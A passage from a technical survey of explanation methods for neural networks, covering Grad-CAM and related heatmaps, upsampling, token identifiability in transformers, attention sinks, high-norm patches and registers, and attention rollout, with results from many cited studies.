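They made two sets of 100 test images, with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal. The seam is visible in these images, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another of its kind. They cropped these pictures so that one animal was mostly in the unseen strip. For each heatmap, they divided the L2 norm of the unseen strip by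 the L2 norm of the whole map.

| Method | How it weights the channels | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the channel masks the image | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the channel is off | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, scaled by activation | 0.238 | 0.228 |
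| Grad-CAM++ | Average with higher derivatives | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights tuned to keep the class score high | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, for any class | 0.517 | 0.558 |

A uniform map would score 0.49, the square root of 0.24, because these ratios are not shares of the highlighting. Any value above zero is an error, but Grad-CAM puts much less in the unseen strip than a uniform map would. Eigen-CAM does slightly worse than a uniform map.

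The highlights in the strip must come from cells that the classifier ignores. Stretching cannot have caused them, because the lowest row of cells that the classifier reads ends far above the strip, and ordinary stretching spreads a score only as far as the neighbouring cells. Gradients did not cause the errors either, since Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use them. Ablation-CAM switches off each channel and measures the real effect, but it then applies that one number to every cell in the channel. Every method in the table except HiResCAM uses a single weight for a whole channel.

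Newer methods still build on per-channel weights. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map, and its main results are for ResNet-50. One weight per channel is right for the last layer of that network, so those results don't show how well the method would work on a network like the masked VGG16.

HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients at the masked cells are zero, but those zeros also leave its stretched map blank from row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Only the rows from 171 down cannot affect the output. The 82 rows in between, about 37% of the image, can affect it, yet HiResCAM can never highlight them. Its scores for the masked cells are correct, but a reader who assumes the network doesn't use the blank region would be wrong about more than half of it.

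Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a smaller network at initialization, before any training. This network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a pooling step and one fully connected layer. They set the weights that read the lower half of the grid to zero and draw all the others at random from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell is at least

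$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $m$ is the patch of the image that the cell covers, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the grid before and after pooling. The bound is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, and it is the same whether the cell is in the half that the network reads or the half that it ignores.

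This result depends largely on the ReLU. With random weights, the sum for each cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU makes the average positive by setting negative values to zero. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM fails to tell the two halves apart in an untrained network, which is weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained one.

### Stretching cells onto pixels

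The grid is usually enlarged by *bilinear interpolation*, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. When a 14-by-14 grid covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the centres of neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart. A cell's influence on the heatmap therefore falls to zero 16 pixels from its centre, horizontally or vertically, regardless of what the network computes.

The bell curve of influence described earlier is called the cell's *effective receptive field*. Researchers can measure it by computing the gradient of the cell with respect to each pixel and averaging over many images. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) instead adds up only the positive gradients. For 20 layers of equal-weight 3-by-3 filters, a formula from Luo and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, while the full window is 41 pixels wide. They also found that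 the effective field grows during training, so it has to be measured on the trained network.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* reports such a measurement for VGG16. A bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically fitted the average influence very well. Using 32 pixels, the curve compares with bilinear interpolation as follows:

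| Distance from the cell's centre | Weight under bilinear interpolation | Influence on the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 16 pixels | 0 | 0.88 |
| 32 pixels | 0 | 0.61 |
| 64 pixels | 0 | 0.14 |

By this measure, the bilinear picture is much too narrow, and HiResCAM's blank region in the masked VGG16 seems to matter in practice. The pixels just below row 88 are only about 17 pixels from the centres of the lowest cells in use, so they probably influence those cells almost as much as the pixels at the centres do.

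*Gaussian upsampling* spreads each cell's score $L(p)$ according to the measured curve, so the score of the pixel at $(x, y)$ is

$$L(x,y) = \sum_p L(p)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_p)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_p)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

where $(x_p, y_p)$ is the centre of cell $p$. The paper combines this with cell scores computed as in HiResCAM, so its results reflect both changes. To test the maps, it masks each image with its own heatmap and records how far the model's confidence falls, a measure known as *Average Drop*. The average fall was 21.9% for the combined method and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. But a wider map hides less of the image. When every method had to keep exactly half of the pixels, the figures were 39.9% and 47.9%, so about two thirds of the advantage disappeared.

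The paper treats both errors as amounts of smoothing. With a narrower curve of 20 pixels, its maps looked much like Grad-CAM's, and it concludes that averaging the gradient smooths the map by an arbitrary amount. That fairly describes how the maps look, but a bell curve moves little credit beyond two or three standard deviations, while a single weight per channel can highlight a cell at the other end of the image. A blurry map doesn't show which error occurred. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, Grad-CAM's highlight around a malignant lesion was more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods, and either error could produce this.

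### Upsamplers that borrow edges from the photograph

Gaussian upsampling makes the picture blurrier, but many users want a sharper one. Learned upsamplers produce maps that follow the outlines of objects. To train one, *FeatUp* shifts, zooms and flips an image slightly and runs the network on every version. It then looks for a fine grid of features that reproduces all the coarse grids when shrunk. The small shifts carry information about detail inside a cell because the features change as an object moves across the cell's border.

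One version of FeatUp also uses the photograph as a guide. It computes each pixel's features from nearby cells, giving more weight to places that look similar in the photograph. The upsampled map's edges therefore come partly from the photograph, and the classifier may not have used them. Suppose a cell covers a dog's paw and the snow next to it, and only the snow raised the score. Bilinear interpolation would highlight both, while a guided upsampler could wrongly highlight only the paw, with a sharp outline.

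A heatmap made with FeatUp also describes a modified network, which may behave slightly differently from the original. FeatUp enlarges the features before applying the classifier, whereas the original network made its prediction from the coarse grid. On 2,000 images, FeatUp improved the Average Drop from 10.24 with bilinear interpolation to 9.83 for the guided version and 8.84 for a version fitted to each image separately. These gains are modest, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues avoid this measure because earlier work identified a flaw in it.

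Later upsamplers differ in the details they produce. *NAF* (2025) shows halos around objects in FeatUp's features, and shows that two other upsamplers produce sharper transitions than its own does. *AnyUp* (2025) found that an upsampler with access to the whole image can fill in a location with information from distant, unrelated objects, so it restricts each pixel to a local window. When several upsamplers produce different fine detail from the same coarse features, at least some of that detail must come from the upsampler.

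*JAFAR* (2025) computes Grad-CAM on upsampled features and describes its maps as sharper and more accurate than those of other upsamplers. It judges this from example pictures, which can show that a map is sharper but not which pixels the model used. Even on tasks with a correct answer, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene, it is unclear how much learned upsampling helps. *Upsample Anything* (2025) found almost no difference between bilinear interpolation and learned methods on one such dataset, though it reports clear benefits on datasets with small objects. *AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida and colleagues, 2026) notes that bilinear interpolation performs as well as several learned upsamplers in recent benchmarks, and its own method learns only a correction to bilinear interpolation.

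Other recent methods use a second model to refine the heatmap. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a heatmap improved with SAM, a model that outlines objects, partly reflects which regions SAM marks as objects.

### Tracing each cell back to its pixels

Gaussian upsampling uses the same curve for every cell and image, but in one photograph a cell may have responded mainly to an ear 60 pixels from its centre. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) trace the pixels that produced each cell's values separately for each image. Their unit is the vector of all channel values at one cell, paired with a map of those pixels called the *instance-specific effective receptive field* (iERF).

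They build these maps one layer at a time. Let $v_j$ be the vector at a cell and $\hat v_{i\to j}$ the part of it that comes from cell $i$ in the layer below. Cell $i$ gets the share

$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\hat v_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

For example, if $v_j$ is (3, 4) and two cells below contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. The shares always add up to 1, and a contribution that points against $v_j$ gets a negative share. The upper cell's iERF is the sum of the lower cells' iERFs, weighted by these shares. At the input layer, a pixel's iERF is the pixel itself. To get a heatmap, Kim and colleagues sum the iERFs of the last layer's cells, weighted by how much each cell supports the class.

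This replaces the stretching with a calculation from the network's own operations. It doesn't correct the first error, because the class weights still come from Grad-CAM's averaged gradients (minus the average score across classes). That is harmless for ResNet-50, but in VGG16 a cell that the classifier barely uses could still get a high weight, and the method would trace the wrong cell back to its pixels.

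Kim and colleagues compared heatmaps on 752 ImageNet photographs. In the table, fidelity measures how faithful a heatmap is to the model, and sparseness measures how concentrated the heatmap is.

| Method | Finest grid | Fidelity, VGG16 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 | Sparseness, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 | 0.175 | 0.128 | 0.466 |
| iERF heatmap | 28 × 28 | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.629 |
| iERF heatmap | 224 × 224 | 0.069 | 0.082 | 0.788 |

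The medium-resolution version beat Grad-CAM on fidelity for both networks. Tracing to single pixels gave the most concentrated map but lower fidelity than Grad-CAM. The fidelity measure may be biased towards smooth maps, because changing one pixel at a time has little effect on these networks.

### Which layer to explain

Taking the map from an earlier layer also makes it finer, because the grid there has more cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate how many cells an object needs. An object that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho N$ cells of a grid with $N$ cells, so a tumour covering 3% of a scan occupies 1.5 cells of a 7-by-7 grid and 5.9 cells of a 14-by-14 grid. The brightest point of a stretched map is always at the centre of a cell. An object less than one cell wide can fall between two centres, and then no choice of weights can put the brightest point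 on it. An object two cells wide and two cells high always contains a centre, which suggests a minimum of about four cells.

Their experiments matched this estimate. Adding a map from a finer layer began to help when object size fell below a threshold somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. With the added map, the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest point fell on the object rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by only 1 point for the largest.

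Using an earlier layer creates other problems, however. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's gradient averaging is harmless only at the last convolutional layer, because that is the only one directly followed by global average pooling. At earlier layers the gradients differ from cell to cell, so Grad-CAM's first error returns. HiResCAM avoids the averaging at any layer, but its guarantee doesn't extend to earlier ones. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM gets much worse at telling classes apart at earlier layers, and they recommend the last convolutional layers as a compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

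Zhou and colleagues got finer maps by changing the network. They removed the final layers of GoogLeNet, which left a 14-by-14 grid instead of a 7-by-7 one, and added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling. The rate at which the network's five best guesses all failed to locate the object fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. The finer maps are exact for the new network, but they don't explain the original GoogLeNet, which was slightly better at classification.

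### Finding the object and finding the evidence

Supporters of CAM methods often point out that the maps are good at locating objects, even though the networks learned only from labels for whole images. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each Grad-CAM map. Using the model's top guess, localization failed for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for a method based on plain pixel gradients. This is useful for finding objects without drawing boxes for training. But finding the object is different from finding the evidence the model used, as the horse and watermark example showed.

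In two comparisons, the map based on less accurate gradients located the object better. On their ResNet-34 variant, where HiResCAM's cell scores are exact, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's maps overlapped better with the outlines of objects than HiResCAM's did (31.8% against 29.1%). They attribute this to Grad-CAM's tendency to spread the highlight over more of the object than the model used. In the second comparison, HiResCAM kept the gradients in full, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method kept only the strongest few patterns in them. On brain scans, at the same layer, their method's maps concentrated 2.19 times as strongly on the tumour as a uniform map would, against 2.02 for HiResCAM's.

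Tests that change the image provide more relevant evidence for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) deleted pixels from 200 photographs of hand signs in the order of their Grad-CAM scores. The model's confidence fell about 2.6 times faster than with random deletion. Restoring pixels in the same order also raised confidence sooner than restoring them at random. The highlighted regions clearly contained evidence that the model relied on. But random order is a weak baseline, and any map that covered the hand would probably beat it. The Grad-CAM maps in this study covered the whole hand and some of the area around it, and the test doesn't show that the outer parts affected the model's confidence.

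It can be hard to tell whether a heatmap shows a real detection or a false location. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained on images in which a small marker reveals one of the classes. The model is right 98% of the time when the marker is present and 63% of the time when it is absent. On images with the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map is always on the marker. On images without it, the brightest point is still at the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a map of pixel gradients.

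The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because the map reveals the shortcut even when the marker is missing. That makes the map a useful warning about the model, but the highlight correctly explains a single prediction only if the plain background at that spot raised the score. Replacing that background and running the model again would show whether it did.

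## Whether a position still stands for its token

A cell in a convolutional network stays over one part of the image, however wide its receptive field. The vector at a transformer position is not tied to its token in this way, because attention heads add information from other positions at every layer. Even so, most word-level and patch-level explanations of inner layers assume that the vector at position 7 still represents token 7 many layers later.

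Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found that three common practices rely on the assumption that a position still stands for its token. Researchers draw attention as lines between words, although it connects vectors that each mix information from several words. They add up the attention a position receives over many layers, although the mix at that position may change from layer to layer. They also train classifiers to predict a word's properties from the vector at its position, without checking how much information about the word remains there.

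A vector can stand for its token in the sense that the token is recoverable from it, or in the sense that the token contributed more to it than any other token did. Brunner and colleagues tested both conditions on BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers, using 408 short texts that averaged 58 tokens.

### Recovering a word from its vector

For each layer, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover a token's starting vector from the vector at its position. They compared the map's output with the starting vectors of all the tokens in the same text and picked the closest match. After the last layer, the match was the right token 93% of the time, while a random guess would be right about once in 58 tries.

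The map was necessary because comparing the vectors directly gave reliable matches only up to about layer 4, after which matches became steadily rarer. A map trained on layer 1 found fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. BERT therefore keeps a token's identity but changes how that identity is encoded across layers.

BERT's starting vectors encode a token's position as well as the word, so the lookup could succeed by recovering the position alone. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. Position may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

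### How much of the vector comes from the word

To measure contributions, Brunner and colleagues introduced *Hidden Token Attribution*. It uses gradients, but takes them from a vector inside the network instead of from the output. Let $x_i$ be the starting vector of token $i$ and $e_j^\ell$ the vector at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. The share of token $i$ is

$$c_{i,j}^\ell = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^\ell / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^\ell / \partial x_k \rVert_2}$$

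The numerator measures how much the vector changes when token $i$ changes slightly, and the denominator makes the shares add up to 1.

| After layer | Median share of a position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A position's own token was always the largest contributor through layer 3, but not always after that. Its final share was 10.7%, compared with 1.7% if all 58 tokens had contributed equally. At every depth, most of the rest came from nearby words, so an explanation that confuses a position with its token will often be wrong by only a word or two.

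At the last layer, the lookup failed for 7% of tokens, while another token had the largest share at 30% of positions. For at least 23% of tokens, therefore, the lookup succeeded even though another token had contributed more to the vector.

For example, suppose each token is a single number and the vector at the first position is $(a,\ 3b + 2c)$, where $a$ is its own token. The gradients with respect to $a$, $b$ and $c$ have norms of 1, 3 and 2, so $a$ has a share of only one sixth, even though the first coordinate is exactly $a$. Conversely, if a vector depends only on its own token but records only whether that token is a noun, the token has a share of 100%, but the vector is the same for "cat" and "dog".

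Neither test shows which information the output uses. The vector at "bank" may contain information about both "bank" and "river", and later layers may use only the information about "river". Crediting the word "bank" would then be spurious localization, even if "bank" is recoverable and contributed the most. The shares also have the usual limits of gradient norms. BERT's percentages don't carry over directly to most current language models, because BERT is small and lets every position attend to the whole text, whereas most current models let a position attend only to itself and earlier ones.

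### Attention pictures that survive shuffling

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *LLMs Explain't*. They planned to study how language models represent abstraction by looking for attention heads that link words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up on this approach after checking whether later vectors still corresponded to tokens. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its starting vector had dropped substantially. They also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the attention pictures still looked linguistically structured.

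They give no numbers for either result and don't explain how they judged whether a picture looked structured. The fall in similarity is also weaker evidence than they suggest. Brunner and colleagues also saw direct matches become rarer, but a linear map still recovered 93% of the tokens. Rotating every vector by 90 degrees would reduce its cosine similarity with the original to zero without losing any information.

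The shuffling result would be more damaging if someone measured it. If an attention picture looks equally convincing after the words are shuffled, its appearance is no evidence that the model related those particular words. But some heads attend by position, for example always to the previous token, and their patterns should stay the same after shuffling. A useful test would measure how much each head's pattern changed.

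### What slows the mixing

Some features of transformers limit mixing between positions. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the starting vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Many heads also add very little, because they put most of their attention on the first token, which is usually a start-of-text marker. Researchers call a token that attracts this much attention an *attention sink*.

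Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks limit mixing. A head weights its *value vectors* by attention and adds them up. Suppose the marker's value vector has length 0.1 and an ordinary word's has length 1. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the marker and 0.1 to the word adds a vector of length 0.19 at most. If it gave all its attention to the word, it would add a vector of length 1.

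Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

They also derive a bound on how far a change in one token can spread:

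$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \bar\alpha^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

The left side measures how sensitive the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers is to token $i$, which is the same kind of quantity that Hidden Token Attribution uses. Each path visits one position per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention on one step of the path, summed over heads, plus a term for staying in place, and $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. If the heads give 80% of their attention to the marker, only 20% is left for steps between ordinary words, and every such step shrinks the product. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

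Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on other positions. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker. This fits their account, but removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. In small models that they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

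Their evidence from model size and text length doesn't have this problem. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% for 70 billion and 78% for 405 billion. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many. Larger models and longer texts create more opportunities for mixing, so a brake on it would be more useful there. But a word-level explanation depends on how much of a word remains at its own position in a large model, which these results don't measure.

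Sinks also make information appear to be where it isn't. In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing from the rest of the text. A heatmap of raw attention would still show the start marker as the most important token.

### High-norm patches and register tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many vision transformers also have a *class token*, which has no patch of its own and gathers information about the whole image. A popular heatmap shows how much attention the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. In many models, the brightest spots on this map are in empty sky or on a blank wall.

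Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to a few patches whose vectors are about ten times as long as the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, they made up 2.4% of patches. They appeared in places where a patch looked much like its neighbours and so added little information. To find out what these *high-norm* patches contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single vectors:

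| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's place in the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% | n/a |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm patch's token had lost much of the information about its own location, but a classifier could identify a car from it almost as well as from the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. If the class token then collects information about a car from a patch of sky, the heatmap highlights the sky. The heatmap correctly shows which position the class token attended to, but the information about the car did not come from the sky's pixels.

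To fix this, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that correspond to no image patch and that the model discards at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared. An algorithm that finds objects from the model's internal vectors located 55.4% of them on one dataset, up from 35.3% without registers. With another model, OpenCLIP, the algorithm's success rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

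Jiang, Dravid and colleagues showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) that the location of a bright spot can depend very little on the picture. Fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP seemed to drive the high norms. By copying these neurons' highest activation to other patches and setting it to zero elsewhere, they could move the bright spots anywhere, even into the shape of a heart. They could also move them to an added token outside the image, which left classification accuracy essentially unchanged. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the high-norm vectors, but they don't have to be at any particular patch.

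Jiang and colleagues also used this method to make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, ignore part of a picture. CLIP often misclassifies an object when an attacker writes another word on it. Moving the high norms onto the writing cut the success rate of this attack from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the writing did. A patch given a high norm in this way evidently loses most of its own content.

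In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) examined where the global information comes from. In 100 photographs, they selected the background patches that drew more of the class token's attention than any patch containing part of an object. In a 24-layer DINOv2 model, these patches attended unusually strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend preferentially to them around layers 18 to 20.

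Ma and colleagues then blocked all attention from patches to the class token. The norms of the selected patches fell by 76%, and their combined share of the class token's attention fell from 29% to 12%. This is good evidence that the patches had been copying from the class token. But ordinary background gained 8 percentage points of attention and patches containing objects gained only 3.5, so the heatmap still wasn't a picture of the object.

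Not every vision transformer behaves this way. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main findings but also found high-norm patches in small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had seen them mainly in large ones. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid as convolutional networks do, they could recover a high-norm token's location from it perfectly, and such tokens were less useful than ordinary ones for identifying the image. In the 24-layer DINOv2, they saw bright spots in the attention map without high norms at the output. Ma and colleagues measured norms one layer earlier because norms drop sharply in that model's last layer, which may explain the difference.

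It is also unclear how much meaning high-norm patches carry. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that features in DINOv2's registers tended to reflect high-level concepts, while those in high-norm patches related more to structure and texture. So registers may not simply take over what the patches stored.

### Image tokens in vision-language models

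A vision-language model passes an image through a vision transformer, converts the resulting patch vectors into tokens and feeds them to a language model together with a question. High-norm patches can therefore cause problems in the language model as well as in the vision transformer. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that every word examined attended to irrelevant image tokens in the same places. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that each high-norm token from the vision transformer received 1.13% of the answer's attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

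Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, disagree on both the attention and the content. They report that the language model in LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied vision-language model, gives these tokens little attention. The tokens were nearly identical from one image to the next, with cosine similarities above 0.99, and removing them barely changed the average benchmark score (52.8 against 52.7). Fan and colleagues conclude that the tokens are placeholders that don't store information about the image.

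The evidence allows for a weaker conclusion. If two vectors are ten times as long as an ordinary one and have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is still 1.4 times as long as an ordinary vector. That part could hold information about the image. The removal test shows that the remaining tokens are enough to answer the questions, but the removed tokens could have held the same information.

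The other image tokens mostly do keep to their own patches. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, a 2024 paper of that title, replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token and found that LLaVA often could no longer identify the object. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used the same approach on three models. The results for the smallest, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, were as follows:

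| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Success at drawing a box around the object | Success at naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Those covering the object | 8% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| Highest by Integrated Gradients | 8% | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| Random | 8% | 35.1% | 56.6% |
| High-norm | 1% | 35.1% | 59.5% |

Replacing the object's tokens lowered the scores far more than replacing the same number of random tokens. It also lowered them more than replacing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, so the object's outline identified the important tokens better than the attribution method did. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object lowered the scores further, to 0.7% and 11.3%, which suggests that some information about the object had spread to neighbouring patches.

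These figures probably overstate how local the evidence is in ordinary photographs. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only images in which the models recognised the object but no longer did once software had painted it out. This prevents a model from guessing "surfboard" from the sea, but it also excludes every picture in which the surroundings would have been enough to identify the object.

A token may keep the content of its patch but not the location. Schaumlöffel and colleagues could read a patch's place in the grid from its vector early in the vision transformer but hardly at all by the end. The language model reconstructs the layout, largely from token order. When the researchers shuffled all the image tokens, success at drawing boxes fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while success at naming objects rose slightly. When they copied an object's tokens into the positions around it, the predicted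 box grew to match, although the object in the photograph was the same size.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared each image token's vector with the vectors of words in about 3 million captions, then asked another AI model whether any of the five closest words fitted the picture. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all layers, 68% of image tokens had a fitting word, compared with 24% under an older method that converts a vector directly into the model's next-word predictions. A word could count as fitting if it described something in the eight surrounding patches or elsewhere in the image, so the 68% doesn't measure how many tokens still represent their own patch.

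How long the image tokens matter depends on the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching to give the image tokens and the text tokens conflicting information. When asked to recognise an object in a natural photograph, the models' answers matched the image tokens in 97% of cases. For questions about how objects were arranged, such as which was on the left, the information moved to the text tokens in the middle layers, and patching the image tokens after that had no effect on the answer. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found most of this spatial information at the words naming the objects, with a little at the tokens next to them. If the question asks where a dog is, explaining the answer from a late layer would require looking at the vector for the word "dog" in the question,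 because changing the vectors for the dog's image patches no longer affects the answer.

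## Attention rollout

Attention in a transformer's later layers connects positions that each hold a mixture of information from several tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to turn these attention weights into scores for the input tokens. The better-known one, *attention rollout*, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, with a term for the skip connection, which adds each layer's output to its input. It needs one run of the model and no gradients. Rollout projects attention between positions onto the input tokens, and the result is only as reliable as the assumption that attention weights measure how much information moves between positions.

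### Multiplying attention across layers

An attention matrix $A$ has one row for each position. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, so each row adds up to 1. Every head in a layer has its own matrix, and rollout normally starts by averaging them. It then treats the layer as if it added the attention-weighted average of the incoming vectors to the vectors themselves. With the vectors as the rows of $X$, the layer's output is

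$$X + AX = (I + A)X$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection. The rows of $I + A$ add up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them to get shares again. Multiplying over $L$ layers gives the rollout matrix:

$$R = \tfrac12(I + A_L)\,\tfrac12(I + A_{L-1})\cdots\tfrac12(I + A_1)$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for position $i$ in the last layer. It is the sum of the weights of all routes from token $j$ to that position. A route passes through one position per layer, and its weight is the product of the weights of its steps. For a classifier that reads only the class token, the heatmap is that token's row of $R$.

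*Attention flow*, the other method, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the largest amount that could flow from a position in the last layer to a token. For a single route with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, rollout gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while flow gives 0.2, the capacity of the narrower pipe. Routes that share a pipe have to share its capacity, so flow needs a maximum-flow algorithm instead of a simple sum over routes. It computes each token's score separately, and the scores needn't add up to 1. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples, flow spread its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout was more focused. Flow is also much slower. Doubling the length of a text multiplies flow's computing time by about 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

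### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

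| Scores taken at | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 (last) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.71, but raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69. The first layer reads vectors that still contain only their own tokens, so attention to a position there is attention to a word. The correlation with gradients was also about the same for rollout at the last layer (0.54) and raw attention at the first (0.53), though flow reached 0.61. Rollout improved the last layer's attention map, but on this model the first layer's raw attention would have done about as well.

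The results were far worse for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that Abnar and Zuidema tested on sentiment classification. The correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention. They advised caution in reading the scores because of the simplifying assumptions behind them.

### A token that adds nothing

Suppose a text has two tokens. Token 1 gives 0.9 of its attention to token 2 and 0.1 to itself, and token 2 attends only to itself. Token 2's value vector, which is all that a head can copy from it, is zero in every layer, so nothing from token 2 ever reaches position 1. Rollout nevertheless gives

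$$\tfrac12(I + A) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 & 0.70 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row contains the scores for position 1. Token 2 gets 0.45 after one layer and about 0.70 after two. After 12 layers it would get more than 0.999, although everything in the vector at position 1 came from token 1.

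Attention sinks with short value vectors are milder versions of this case, and rollout counts the attention they receive in full.

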